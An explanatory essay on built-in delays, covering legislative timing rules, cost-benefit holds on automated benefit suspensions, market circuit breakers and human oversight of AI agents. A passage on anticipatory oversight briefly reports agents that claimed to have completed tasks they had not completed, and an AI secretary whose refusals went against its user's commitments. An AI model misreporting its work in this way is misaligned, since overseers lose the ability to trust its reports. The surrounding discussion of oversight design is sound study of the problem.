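Constitutions and parliamentary rules already contain many deliberate delays. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, call restrictions on when a law may pass or take effect "timing rules". They argue that legislatures do and should use these rules to reduce agency problems and to limit errors of deliberation, such as voting in a panic. Agency problems arise when people who act for others serve themselves instead, as when party leaders exploit ordinary members or members exploit voters. Gersen and Posner add that timing also affects who gains, because a benefit that arrives later may go to different people.

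A waiting period mainly helps those who did not write the bill. According to *Read the Bill Rule for Congress*, Republicans who won the US House of Representatives in 2010 responded to a campaign against rushed legislation by changing the House rules to give members and the public three days to see a bill before a vote. Three days is enough to find a favour somebody slipped into the text, but hardly enough to understand a thousand pages. The rule's weakness is that a House majority, which is usually the side in a hurry, can waive it.

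Thomas Jefferson wanted a year between the final text of a bill and the vote, with a two-thirds majority required for anything faster. Blackman (2013), in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, proposes a different exception for emergencies, under which the legislature could pass an urgent law at once, but the law would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority renewed it. A law passed under a false claim of emergency would therefore last only a short time without supermajority support.

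Repeated readings require a chamber to decide on a bill more than once. In the House of Commons, members debate the bill's principle at second reading, a committee usually examines its clauses, and the House considers it a final time at third reading. A majority that formed in anger has to hold together through every stage. However, requiring several stages does not guarantee any time between them. Parliament recalled its members on Saturday 12 April 2025 and took the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill through every stage in both Houses that day.

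Delayed commencement puts time between a law's passage and its taking effect. Under the US Constitution's Twenty-seventh Amendment, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election. Members may vote themselves a rise, but voters can remove them before they collect it. The delay addresses the agency problem of legislators setting their own pay, and Congress cannot waive it by a simple vote.

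A suspensive veto lets one body postpone a law it cannot defeat. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the House of Lords can delay most bills that begin in the Commons by about a year, and bills that deal only with taxes and spending by a month. The Commons can then send the bill for royal assent without the Lords' agreement. The Lords keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, since a government that could postpone its own election might never have to answer for what it did. The delay gives opponents time to persuade the public but leaves the final decision to the elected chamber. The 1911 Act allowed a delay of roughly two years, which the Commons cut to one in 1949 using that Act's own procedure.

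Courts practise a less formal kind of delay. Allensworth, in *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty*, finds that the US Supreme Court sometimes rejects new scientific arguments for changing a rule, then later changes the rule because of them. She sees this as a way to respond to science without overreacting to it. It resembles the case for waiting for missing facts, except that the Court is waiting for evidence to prove reliable.

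The benefits agency could copy most of these devices. It could publish a change to its matching rules some weeks before using it, or give an outside body the power to delay the change for a month. Either would have been more useful against HMRC's workshop decision than reviewing each file again. But the agency's managers must not be able to waive the delay themselves, or it will fail when they most want to hurry.

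### Who sets the tempo

Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, thinks that Rosa, Scheuerman and others exaggerate how helpless democracies are. He disputes the idea of desynchronisation, that the economy and technology now move too fast for democratic institutions to steer. In his view, speed is a poor guide to what a state can control. Governments may be able to regulate fast-moving investment, yet they have struggled for decades with the slow-moving problems of global warming and ageing populations.

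Saward adds that politicians manage the appearance of speed. A mayor may announce urgent action in public and then consult widely and slowly in private, or do the reverse. So when officials say there is no time for a review, the urgency may be a matter of presentation. A reviewer could ask what would happen if the decision came a week later, and who set the deadline.

He also finds the idea of "slow democracy" evocative but fuzzy. He argues that democracies differ and that people can design their tempo. He suggests parliamentary committees with some protection from ministers, formal delays for public comment or pilot projects, referendums in several stages, and more power for local bodies. He does not test whether these proposals would work together. HMRC's experience suggests that pilots, at least, also need a rule about changes made before rollout. HMRC dropped the payroll check after its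 pilot, so the scheme it rolled out was untested in an important respect.

The sociologist Judy Wajcman rejects the idea that technology imposes speed. In *Pressed for Time* (2015) she argues that people build demands on time into their devices, and that the same device can save or consume time depending on how they organise their work and homes. Rosa's evidence partly supports her. He cites a 1975 American survey in which people with washing machines spent four minutes a day more at home than people without them. He concludes that households use the time they save to do more, although owning a machine did not force anyone to wash more clothes.

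For an agency, this means somebody chose to suspend payments before asking questions. HMRC later reversed that order and still used the data match. Wajcman's point is less reassuring to a caseworker with 200 files and a weekly target. She didn't choose the pace and can't change it, so it makes little practical difference to her that a person set it rather than the machine.

### Who can afford to wait

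A democracy that sets its own pace may still choose one that suits the people already in charge. Delay favours the status quo and anyone who can afford to wait. A company can pay lobbyists for another year while a tenants' group runs out of volunteers. Scheuerman notes that suffragists, campaigners against child labour and New Dealers all attacked the American amendment procedure as a barrier to reform. LSE's *Lies are fast, truth is slow* (2017) defends the slower rhythms of democracy but sees a "potential authoritarianism in slowness", in the weight of tradition and the appeal of nostalgia.

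The British government introduced a bill for Irish Home Rule in 1912. The House of Lords rejected it, but under the Parliament Act they could only delay it. By the time it became law in September 1914, Britain was at war, and Parliament suspended it the same day. It never took effect. The war was much of the reason, but the Lords had delayed the law until after the war began.

One defense of delay, The Brooklyn Rail (2017), distinguishes slowness built into a democracy's design from slowness caused by its malfunction, and accepts that people are right to be impatient with institutions that fail to deliberate. That is fair, although the two kinds can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. A practical test is whether anyone is using the time, for instance to hear witnesses or amend the bill.

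Delaying when a reform takes effect can also help it pass. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* builds on an argument by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal that lawmakers who would refuse a difficult change today may accept one that starts later. Presumably a later start makes it harder for them to know who will lose. The argument doesn't support a waiting period before the vote, which gives opponents longer to organise.

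*SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen's research proposal about democracy under rapid change, argues that governments can either bypass democratic procedure to act in time or follow it and solve problems too late. Van Kersbergen expects both to deepen public disenchantment. An emergency law that expires soon eases this dilemma when the measure is reversible, but it does not help with a decision that cannot be undone, such as a deportation into danger.

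For automated decisions, the strength of the objection that delay favors the status quo depends heavily on which decision is delayed. A hold before a suspension preserves an income the family already has, and the agency can bear the wait much more easily than the family can. But for a family applying for its first payment, the status quo is having no money, so the objection applies in full to a hold on approval.

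## When waiting is worth its cost

A hold costs something in every case, including the many in which the machine was right, and earns it back only when a reviewer stops a mistake. On average, a hold pays when

**e × d × H > r + w + (1 − e) × f × M**

The values below are invented for the benefits agency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of the machine's decisions that are wrong | 4% |
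| d | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 60% |
| H | Harm from an error that the reviewer does not catch | £2,000 |
| r | Cost of reviewing one case | £20 |
| w | Cost of waiting, per case | £10 |
| f | Share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses | 1% |
| M | Cost of each wrongful reversal | £500 |

Of every 100 flags, four are wrong. The caseworker catches 60% of those, and each catch avoids £2,000 of harm, so the hold's benefit averages £48 per flag. Review and waiting cost the agency £30 per flag. The caseworker also cancels 1% of the 96 correct suspensions, at £500 each, which adds £4.80 per flag. Subtracting the total cost of £34.80 leaves a net benefit of £13.20 per flag, or £132,000 a month on 10,000 flags.

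Now suppose the caseworker catches only 30% of the errors. The gain falls to £24, the cost stays at £34.80, and the hold loses £108,000 a month. The software is the same and the hold still lasts five days. A pause is only as good as the review inside it, and with these numbers the review has to catch at least 43.5% of the errors. (Much depends on the caseworker's workload and on how far she relies on the machine's answer.)

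Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious may not help, because she would probably reverse more correct suspensions. If she reversed 5% of the correct ones, the cost would rise to £54, eliminating the gain from catching 60% of the errors.

Averages can also make a review look more valuable than it is. Suppose half the errors do £500 of harm and half do £3,500, so the average is still £2,000. A caseworker who catches 90% of the smaller errors and 30% of the larger ones still catches 60% overall, but the gain is only £30, which is less than the hold costs. This could easily happen if the families with the most complicated lives are both the hardest to check and the worst hurt by losing the money.

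### Putting real numbers in

HMRC's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that child benefit cost £13.3 billion in 2024-25 and went to about seven million families, or about £1,900 per family. Five more days of payment would cost about £26 per family. HMRC loses that money only when the claimant is ineligible, as in 38% of the first rollout's cases, so the average loss is about £10 per case. Waiting a month would have cost about £60 per case, or £1.4 million in all, if the ineligible families' payments were about average. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (National Audit Office) reports that the rollout saved £60 million.

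HMRC's matches were also wrong far more than 4% of the time, and an early payroll check might have caught about 22% of cases. With the invented costs for review and wrongful reversals, a five-day hold for that check would have been worthwhile if each wrongful suspension did at least £145 of harm, a little less than one month's child benefit.

The error rate can change between a trial and full use. The National Audit Office calculates that HMRC confirmed ineligibility in 54% of the matches it investigated during the pilot, but in only 38% during the rollout. The Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned, and analyse how risks differ between groups of claimants. For instance, families in Northern Ireland may need a hold even if the average family does not.

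Harm is the hardest figure to estimate, and an agency's accounts may be the worst place to look for it. Dunton reports that HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by the end of April 2026. HMRC had suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, so compensation averaged less than 40p per eligible claimant affected. An agency that used this figure as the value of H would never hold anything. It should also count overdraft fees, missed rent, hours on the telephone and distress. Quick correction and backdated payments reduce but don't eliminate this harm, so they weaken the case for a hold.

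### Who bears the delay

When the agency holds a suspension, claimants receive the £48 gain and the agency bears almost all of the £34.80 cost. A manager who looks only at the agency's budget will see a loss of £34.80 per flag, however good the review is.

Delaying an approved payment does the reverse. Suppose the software approves a family's first payment and the agency waits five days to check for a mistake. Finding one saves the agency money, but every eligible family goes without the payment for those five days. If the wait costs families £40 per case, because some will have to borrow, and the other numbers stay the same, the total cost is £64.80 against a gain of £48, so the hold isn't worthwhile. But the manager's budget leaves out the £40, which makes the hold look worthwhile at £24.80.

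So an agency that counts only its own money will tend to hold grants and rush suspensions, which is the wrong way round. Adding up pounds also understates the problem, since £10 matters more to a family at its overdraft limit than to the Treasury. (Holding a refusal is different again. It helps a new applicant only if the agency pays something in the meantime.)

### When a decision cannot be undone

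In the 1970s, economists studying threats to the environment worked out a more general argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined activities whose harm to the environment is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. They argued that a planner who expects to learn more, but makes an irreversible choice now, gives up the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of that chance option value, or quasi-option value.

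This two-period example uses invented numbers and the model from *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023). A planner can clear a forest for farming, which would earn 20 in the first period and 80 in the second. There is a 40% chance that the forest contains something worth 200, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The planner will find out which at the start of the second period.

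- Clearing the forest now earns 100 and has an expected loss of 80, so it is worth 20.
- Never clearing it is worth 0.
- Waiting gives up the first 20. There is then a 60% chance that the forest proves worthless and the planner can clear it and earn 80, so waiting is worth 48.

A planner who compared only the first two choices would clear the forest, but waiting is better by 28, which is the option value. A planner who must decide at once should clear the forest if the chance that it is valuable is 50% or less. If the planner can wait, clearing immediately makes sense only if that chance is about 17% or less.

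Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having made that substitution, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts". The benefits agency would make the same substitution if it argued that its suspensions are worth making immediately because 96% of them are right. The suspensions may well be worth making, but five days of checking might still improve them.

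Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something during the wait and can still change course afterwards. A delay therefore has no option value if the suspended decision sits unread in a queue, or if the reviewer has no authority to cancel it.

Adding a bonus for irreversibility to the left side of the inequality would count it twice, though. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* warns against adding option value as a separate benefit, because a proper comparison of acting now with waiting and then choosing already includes it. The inequality makes that comparison, and irreversibility enters it through H. Stopping a benefit payment that the agency can restore next week has a lower H than deporting someone into danger.

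Option value is not always large. A study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Most agencies would probably do better to measure how many errors their reviewers catch than to refine a theory of irreversibility.

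### When waiting does the damage

The forest stays as it is while the planner waits, but many other problems get worse. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that the cost of a policy and the damage it would prevent can both be irreversible, and that these "work in opposite directions". A government has a reason to wait if it can't recover the money it spends, but the damage done in the meantime may be permanent.

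Pindyck's example is a $2 billion policy that would end emissions of a pollutant. The pollutant does $20 of harm per ton each year, and in ten years the government will learn whether the figure is really $10 or $30. Adopting the policy now has a net value of $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But waiting ten years is worth $87 million more, because there is a 50% chance the government will learn that it doesn't need to spend the money. This assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage done during the wait lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

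In an emergency, waiting does serious and often permanent damage, so the argument for option value may favour acting. Suppose a bank's software flags a transfer as fraud. If the bank delays blocking it for an hour while someone reads the file, the money leaves and may be impossible to recover. The bank would do better to freeze the transfer for that hour and then release or block it. This delays an honest customer by an hour, which is usually tolerable, though not if the payment is for urgent surgery. A pause is of little use when no temporary measure would be safe whether the software is right or wrong.

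Waiting can also harm other cases. Most models of option value give the planner just one project, but Heyes and Kapur study a planner who can carry out only a limited number at once. A postponed project competes with whatever arrives next, so deciding early and "keeping the desk clear" has some benefit. The benefit grows with the expected importance of future projects and shrinks if those projects are also likely to gain from delay. For the benefits agency, this means that w is higher than it looks when the office is busy, because holding a trivial case may delay a serious one that arrives later.

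The same trade-off applies to AI models over seconds. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closed. When the task paused while a model reasoned, more reasoning helped all six models compared, raising Claude Opus 5's success rate from 62% to 70%. When simulated time passed as the model generated text, more reasoning lowered Claude's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time.

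*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures how much of the time the decision in force is correct. In one scenario, call-centre software has to pause the recording while a customer reads out card details. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 99.9% of the time when lateness didn't count. When it did, Astra kept a correct decision in force only 49.5% of the time, because the situation had often changed before its answer arrived. That score is an average over situations that update at intervals ranging from half a second to eight seconds. When updates came every eight seconds, Astra scored 87.5%.

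The best system in that benchmark combined a fast model with a slower one that corrected it, and scored 69.5%. But in another pairing, the two models did worse together than the fast one did alone when updates came every second and late corrections could replace newer answers. A caseworker who reads a file on Monday and confirms the suspension on Friday could similarly rely on outdated information if a payslip arrived on Wednesday.

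These benchmarks use artificial tasks that last seconds or minutes, so they are more relevant to blocking payments than to deciding benefit claims, where a family's entitlement rarely changes while a caseworker reads its file.

### Early and late checks

A check may cost about the same at every stage but do far more good at some stages than at others. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* gives three criteria for a slowdown that correspond roughly to terms in the inequality. The delay to the work is part of w, the human attention required is r, and the opportunities created for oversight affect d. As machines do their part faster and more cheaply, human attention makes up more of the total cost, even if reviewers' hourly cost does not rise.

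The paper also argues that a late intervention can waste more work than an early one. An AI agent might choose a software component, then write the code and tests that depend on it before a developer looks. Changing the component at the outset would have been easy, but by this point the developer may have to discard much of the work. But a developer who steps in too early may not know enough to choose well, and frequent interruptions waste time. The paper accepts that some oversight needs no slowdown, because people can monitor the work as it proceeds or review it afterwards.

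This proposal is plausible but has little direct evidence so far. It draws on a review of 20 sources about slow software development. Twelve come from outside the academic literature, and most of the 20 assume that people write the code themselves. The experiments comparing early pauses with later review have not yet been done.

HMRC's payroll check illustrates the difference in practice. Dunton reports that HMRC kept the check for the first rollout but moved it to the end of the enquiry, where it could only restore money the family had already gone without.

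## Stops that are set in advance

A bank can freeze a suspicious transfer for an hour while someone reads the file, but some automated systems do serious damage within seconds. For those systems, people have to write the stopping rule beforehand, with a trigger that a machine can check and a hold that begins without anyone's approval. American stock exchanges have had such rules since 1988. Their stops have worked at times and misfired at others, and a similar rule in China may have made a crash worse.

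### Seven, thirteen and twenty per cent

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that trading had stopped in places even without a planned halt, because buyers ran out and systems failed. It thought exchanges should design their stops in advance rather than rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988.

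The current rules date from 2012. Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 companies, with its closing value on the previous trading day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

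The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes a separate rule for individual shares. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange matches the waiting orders in an auction, and trading resumes by default. No official decides whether a particular fall warrants a halt or whether the market is ready to reopen.

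The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and advisers from trading firms, found that all 9,000 or so shares stopped trading promptly, and that every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The only manual step it describes was at CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands during those delays.

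The MWCB Working Group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Quoted prices became steadier after each halt, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually fluctuate more than later in the day. Prices would probably have steadied somewhat without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

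### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because its first threshold was then 10%.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the flash crash. Their findings form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, and used a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. *The Flash Crash*, a journal article about high-frequency trading that day, quotes the two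 agencies' figures. The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 CME's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The software checks for a chain reaction in which a falling price sets off automatic sell orders that would push the price down further. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. CME Group reports that the contract reopened at about 1,056 and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

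The five-second hold covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover, because their buyers had withdrawn too, and a few traded at a penny. The regulators' staffs counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The five-second hold interrupted a loop between programs and gave buyers' orders time to arrive, but nobody can think through a market in five seconds. It supports the philosophical argument for delay as a way to break a routine. It also gives some support to the argument about missing facts, since a new buy order is information about what someone will pay. It provides no evidence that people judge better when they have longer. The staffs thought that a pause lets traders reassess their strategies and lets programs reset, but only the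 programs could have done much of that before 2:45:33.

We can't tell from one episode whether the hold caused the recovery, either. A halt that happens to come at the bottom always looks successful, and nobody knows where the price would have gone without it. A joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right, because people who have just heard about a pandemic need longer than that to work out what an airline is worth, though programs can stop reacting to one another in five seconds.

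### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, malfunctioned, and Knight had no procedure for stopping it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched that code on. The code had once counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code, so it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

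The server turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that identified it, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and could not block orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

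The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too and made the losses worse.

Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, longer than many caseworkers get with a file. Their main problem was that they had to think while the damage continued at $10 million a minute, and under that pressure they made a bad guess. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have let the same people investigate with the orders switched off. The SEC describes an even simpler control that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

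### Rushing to beat the halt

A stop that everyone knows about can change behaviour before it takes effect. Traders who expect trading to halt if prices fall to a certain level have a reason to sell before then, and their selling pushes prices closer to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it reached the 5% threshold about 12 minutes after the opening, and the 7% threshold only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

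The speed of that second fall looks like a magnet effect. With the index already down 5%, sellers knew that a fall of another two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. In the same year a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first American threshold from 7% to 10%. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index also fell about 6% on 26 January, when no breaker was in force. The rule probably increased that week's losses, though it is hard to know by how much.

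Studies of price limits on individual shares have reached different conclusions. In Taiwan, where a share could move no more than 7% in a day, David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and two co-authors found in 2003 that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, a pattern called the magnet effect. They found only weak evidence of it near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain in 2007. Reaching a limit there led to a short auction, so traders had less reason to fear being shut out of trading.

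The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea that the American 7% and 13% thresholds have a magnet effect. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Both cases support its view, but they are only two. The Group also argued that 7% had no special pull because prices kept falling after the 7% halts. This is less convincing, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, not whether they settle there. On 16 March the index was down 7% one second after the opening, so nobody had time to see the halt coming during regular trading. The best test is 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt. The Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which gives sellers the strongest reason to hurry. No market fall has reached it since the rule began.

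### Choosing a trigger

Changes to the American thresholds have mostly corrected the previous mistake. In 1988 the exchanges set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then 12%. They later raised it to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that on 27 October 1997 this was a fall of only 4.5%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour and resumed, and the market closed early when the index had lost another 200 points. SEC staff found little sign that the market had been short of buyers. As in China's rule, the two thresholds were close together and the second closed the market for the day, which may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

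The exchanges then switched to percentages, but set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high for the flash crash to trigger. The present thresholds are a compromise. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% below the previous close on only 16 days, so false alarms should be rare.

Exchanges also shortened the first halt, from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes and then 15, as their systems became faster at handling a backlog of orders. How long a stop should last and how it should end depend on what has to happen during it. A market can restart automatically because new orders may have solved the problem, but Knight's router would still have been broken after 15 minutes. In a case like that, someone should have to confirm that the fault is gone before the system restarts.

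As well as holding each suspension, a benefits agency could set a similar trigger for its whole scheme. In the earlier invented figures, the caseworker cancels about 3.4% of suspensions, including a few correct ones. The agency could decide in advance to stop the data match from producing suspensions if cancellations exceed 10% in any week, and to let only someone outside the fraud team restart it. With a comparable rule, HMRC might not have opened thousands more enquiries after recognising the problem in October 2025.

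This trigger fails if caseworkers get tired and confirm everything, because cancellations then fall to zero and the match keeps running, however bad the data are. The agency would do better to have someone else check a random sample and to base the trigger on the percentage of errors in it, since a fixed number of errors would mean less as the scheme grew.

Rosenbacke and colleagues favor the exchanges' stop because people wrote its rules calmly in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. The discretion moves to whoever defines the trigger and whoever verifies that it has been met. A private company calculates the S&P 500, and the MWCB Working Group wanted a separate body to run an independent calculation as a safeguard. The Group also preferred an index to a single traded product, because a brief shortage of buyers can distort one product's price and set off a false halt.

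Agencies' triggers are often much vaguer than a stock index. If a rule requires a pause for "complex" or "high-risk" cases, the official who classifies a case decides whether it gets one. A manager in a hurry can reclassify cases to the same effect as abolishing the pause. The agency should therefore treat a change to the trigger as seriously as a change to the rule. It should also test the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority as unproven until someone has used or tested it, and the American exchanges test their circuit breakers four times a year.

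### Building the reasons in earlier

If people can decide in advance when a machine must stop, they might also build more of their reasons for acting into it, so that it needs to pause less often. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps of their own. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would gain little from it if she had to approve every message, but if she looked only at overall patterns afterwards, she might find out too late that it had been declining her students' requests for supervision. Each refusal had a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment, but together they went against her commitment to teaching.

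The proposal draws on the idea of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. They note that it still has no generally accepted definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour follows the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
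- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

Neither condition requires a person to be present at the moment of action, which makes both attractive for fast systems. They also help to explain the market failures. Knight had no reason to keep sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Another part of its system registered the completion, but the router kept sending orders, so tracking failed. Tracing failed too, because nobody at Knight realised that the old code was still on the server. The 1997 halt tracked a fall of a set number of points rather than the shortage of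 buyers it was meant to address. In 2010 buyers did disappear, but the market-wide rule did not halt trading.

Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the next action, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They want the head of the research group to write her distal reasons into a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda would cover the agent's purposes, the limits on its actions, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She would then inspect its behaviour over days or weeks and revise the agenda. The agenda can't be a simple list of rules, because many reasons have exceptions. For instance, the agent should normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists,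 but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

They present this as a complement to intervention during the work. The conditions for handing a matter back are triggers, and an agent that waits for an answer has put its action on hold. The agenda can reduce how many actions need a hold. That may be enough for the secretary's routine messages, since the researcher can apologise for a declined meeting and rearrange it.

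It offers less protection when the first mistake is serious. The researcher might learn that her confidentiality rule was too loose only when she discovers that the agent has sent out an unpublished manuscript. Similarly, someone at HMRC could have allowed in advance for how families in Northern Ireland travel, but HMRC learned of it only after it had stopped their money. A hold can protect the first family affected, even if nobody anticipated the problem, provided that the reviewer checks the right records or asks the family. An agenda also cannot contain a fact about one claimant that has yet to reach the agency.

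The triggers for handing a matter back can also fail. An agent told to ask when it is uncertain won't ask when it is confident and wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported completing tasks they had not completed. A trigger checked by separate software, such as a limit on an account, is safer than one that depends on the agent's own report, and Baum and colleagues include such outside monitors in their proposal.

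They concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. An organisation could write the documents, hold the meetings and change nothing. They think their requirements would make this easier to detect but would not prevent it. They would also hold the researcher answerable for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong. She would owe the student an explanation but would not necessarily deserve blame. This addresses the demand for someone to answer for a decision, although the explanation comes after the student has lost the supervision.

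Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account but do not test it, and they leave open whether current systems can meet its requirements. They conclude that people should delay deploying any high-risk system that cannot. That delay would be much longer than any hold on a single decision, and it would come before the system had affected anyone.

Their account of responsibility covers one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it applies to an institution, so it does not yet cover most decisions that governments automate. In a benefits agency, ministers set the aims, analysts write the data match and caseworkers confirm the results, so someone would first have to decide who writes the agenda and who may change it.

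## What people do with the pause

In the hypothetical benefits agency, the five-day hold is worthwhile only if the caseworker catches at least 43.5% of the wrong suspensions. She might catch more if she had more time, or if a step in the process made her think before accepting the flag. Researchers have tested both approaches on people who make decisions with the help of AI, and their results conflict.

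### Five ways to slow a reviewer down

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where a hasty conclusion can be fatal. People in these fields use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Designers have since built similar steps into AI tools, and some call the result frictional AI.

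| Intervention | What the caseworker would do |
|---|---|
| Plain delay | Wait 30 seconds before the flag appears |
| Own view first | Record whether she would suspend the payment, then see what the software concluded |
| Answer on request | Work from the file, and click to see the software's conclusion only if she wants it |
| Questions | Explain how an honest claimant might have produced the same record |
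| Written reasons | Give a reason whether she confirms the suspension or cancels it |

The second and third are harder to arrange at the agency than in a laboratory. A file reaches the caseworker only because the software has flagged it, so she knows the software's answer before she opens it. To get her own view first, the agency would have to mix in files that the software had not flagged.

Requiring a written reason only for disagreement can also push reviewers towards agreement. Radiologists in Switzerland tried a prototype that let them accept the AI's diagnosis without explanation but made them name an alternative if they rejected it, so agreeing was quicker. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference, although a tired caseworker can still type the same phrase, such as "records checked", for every case.

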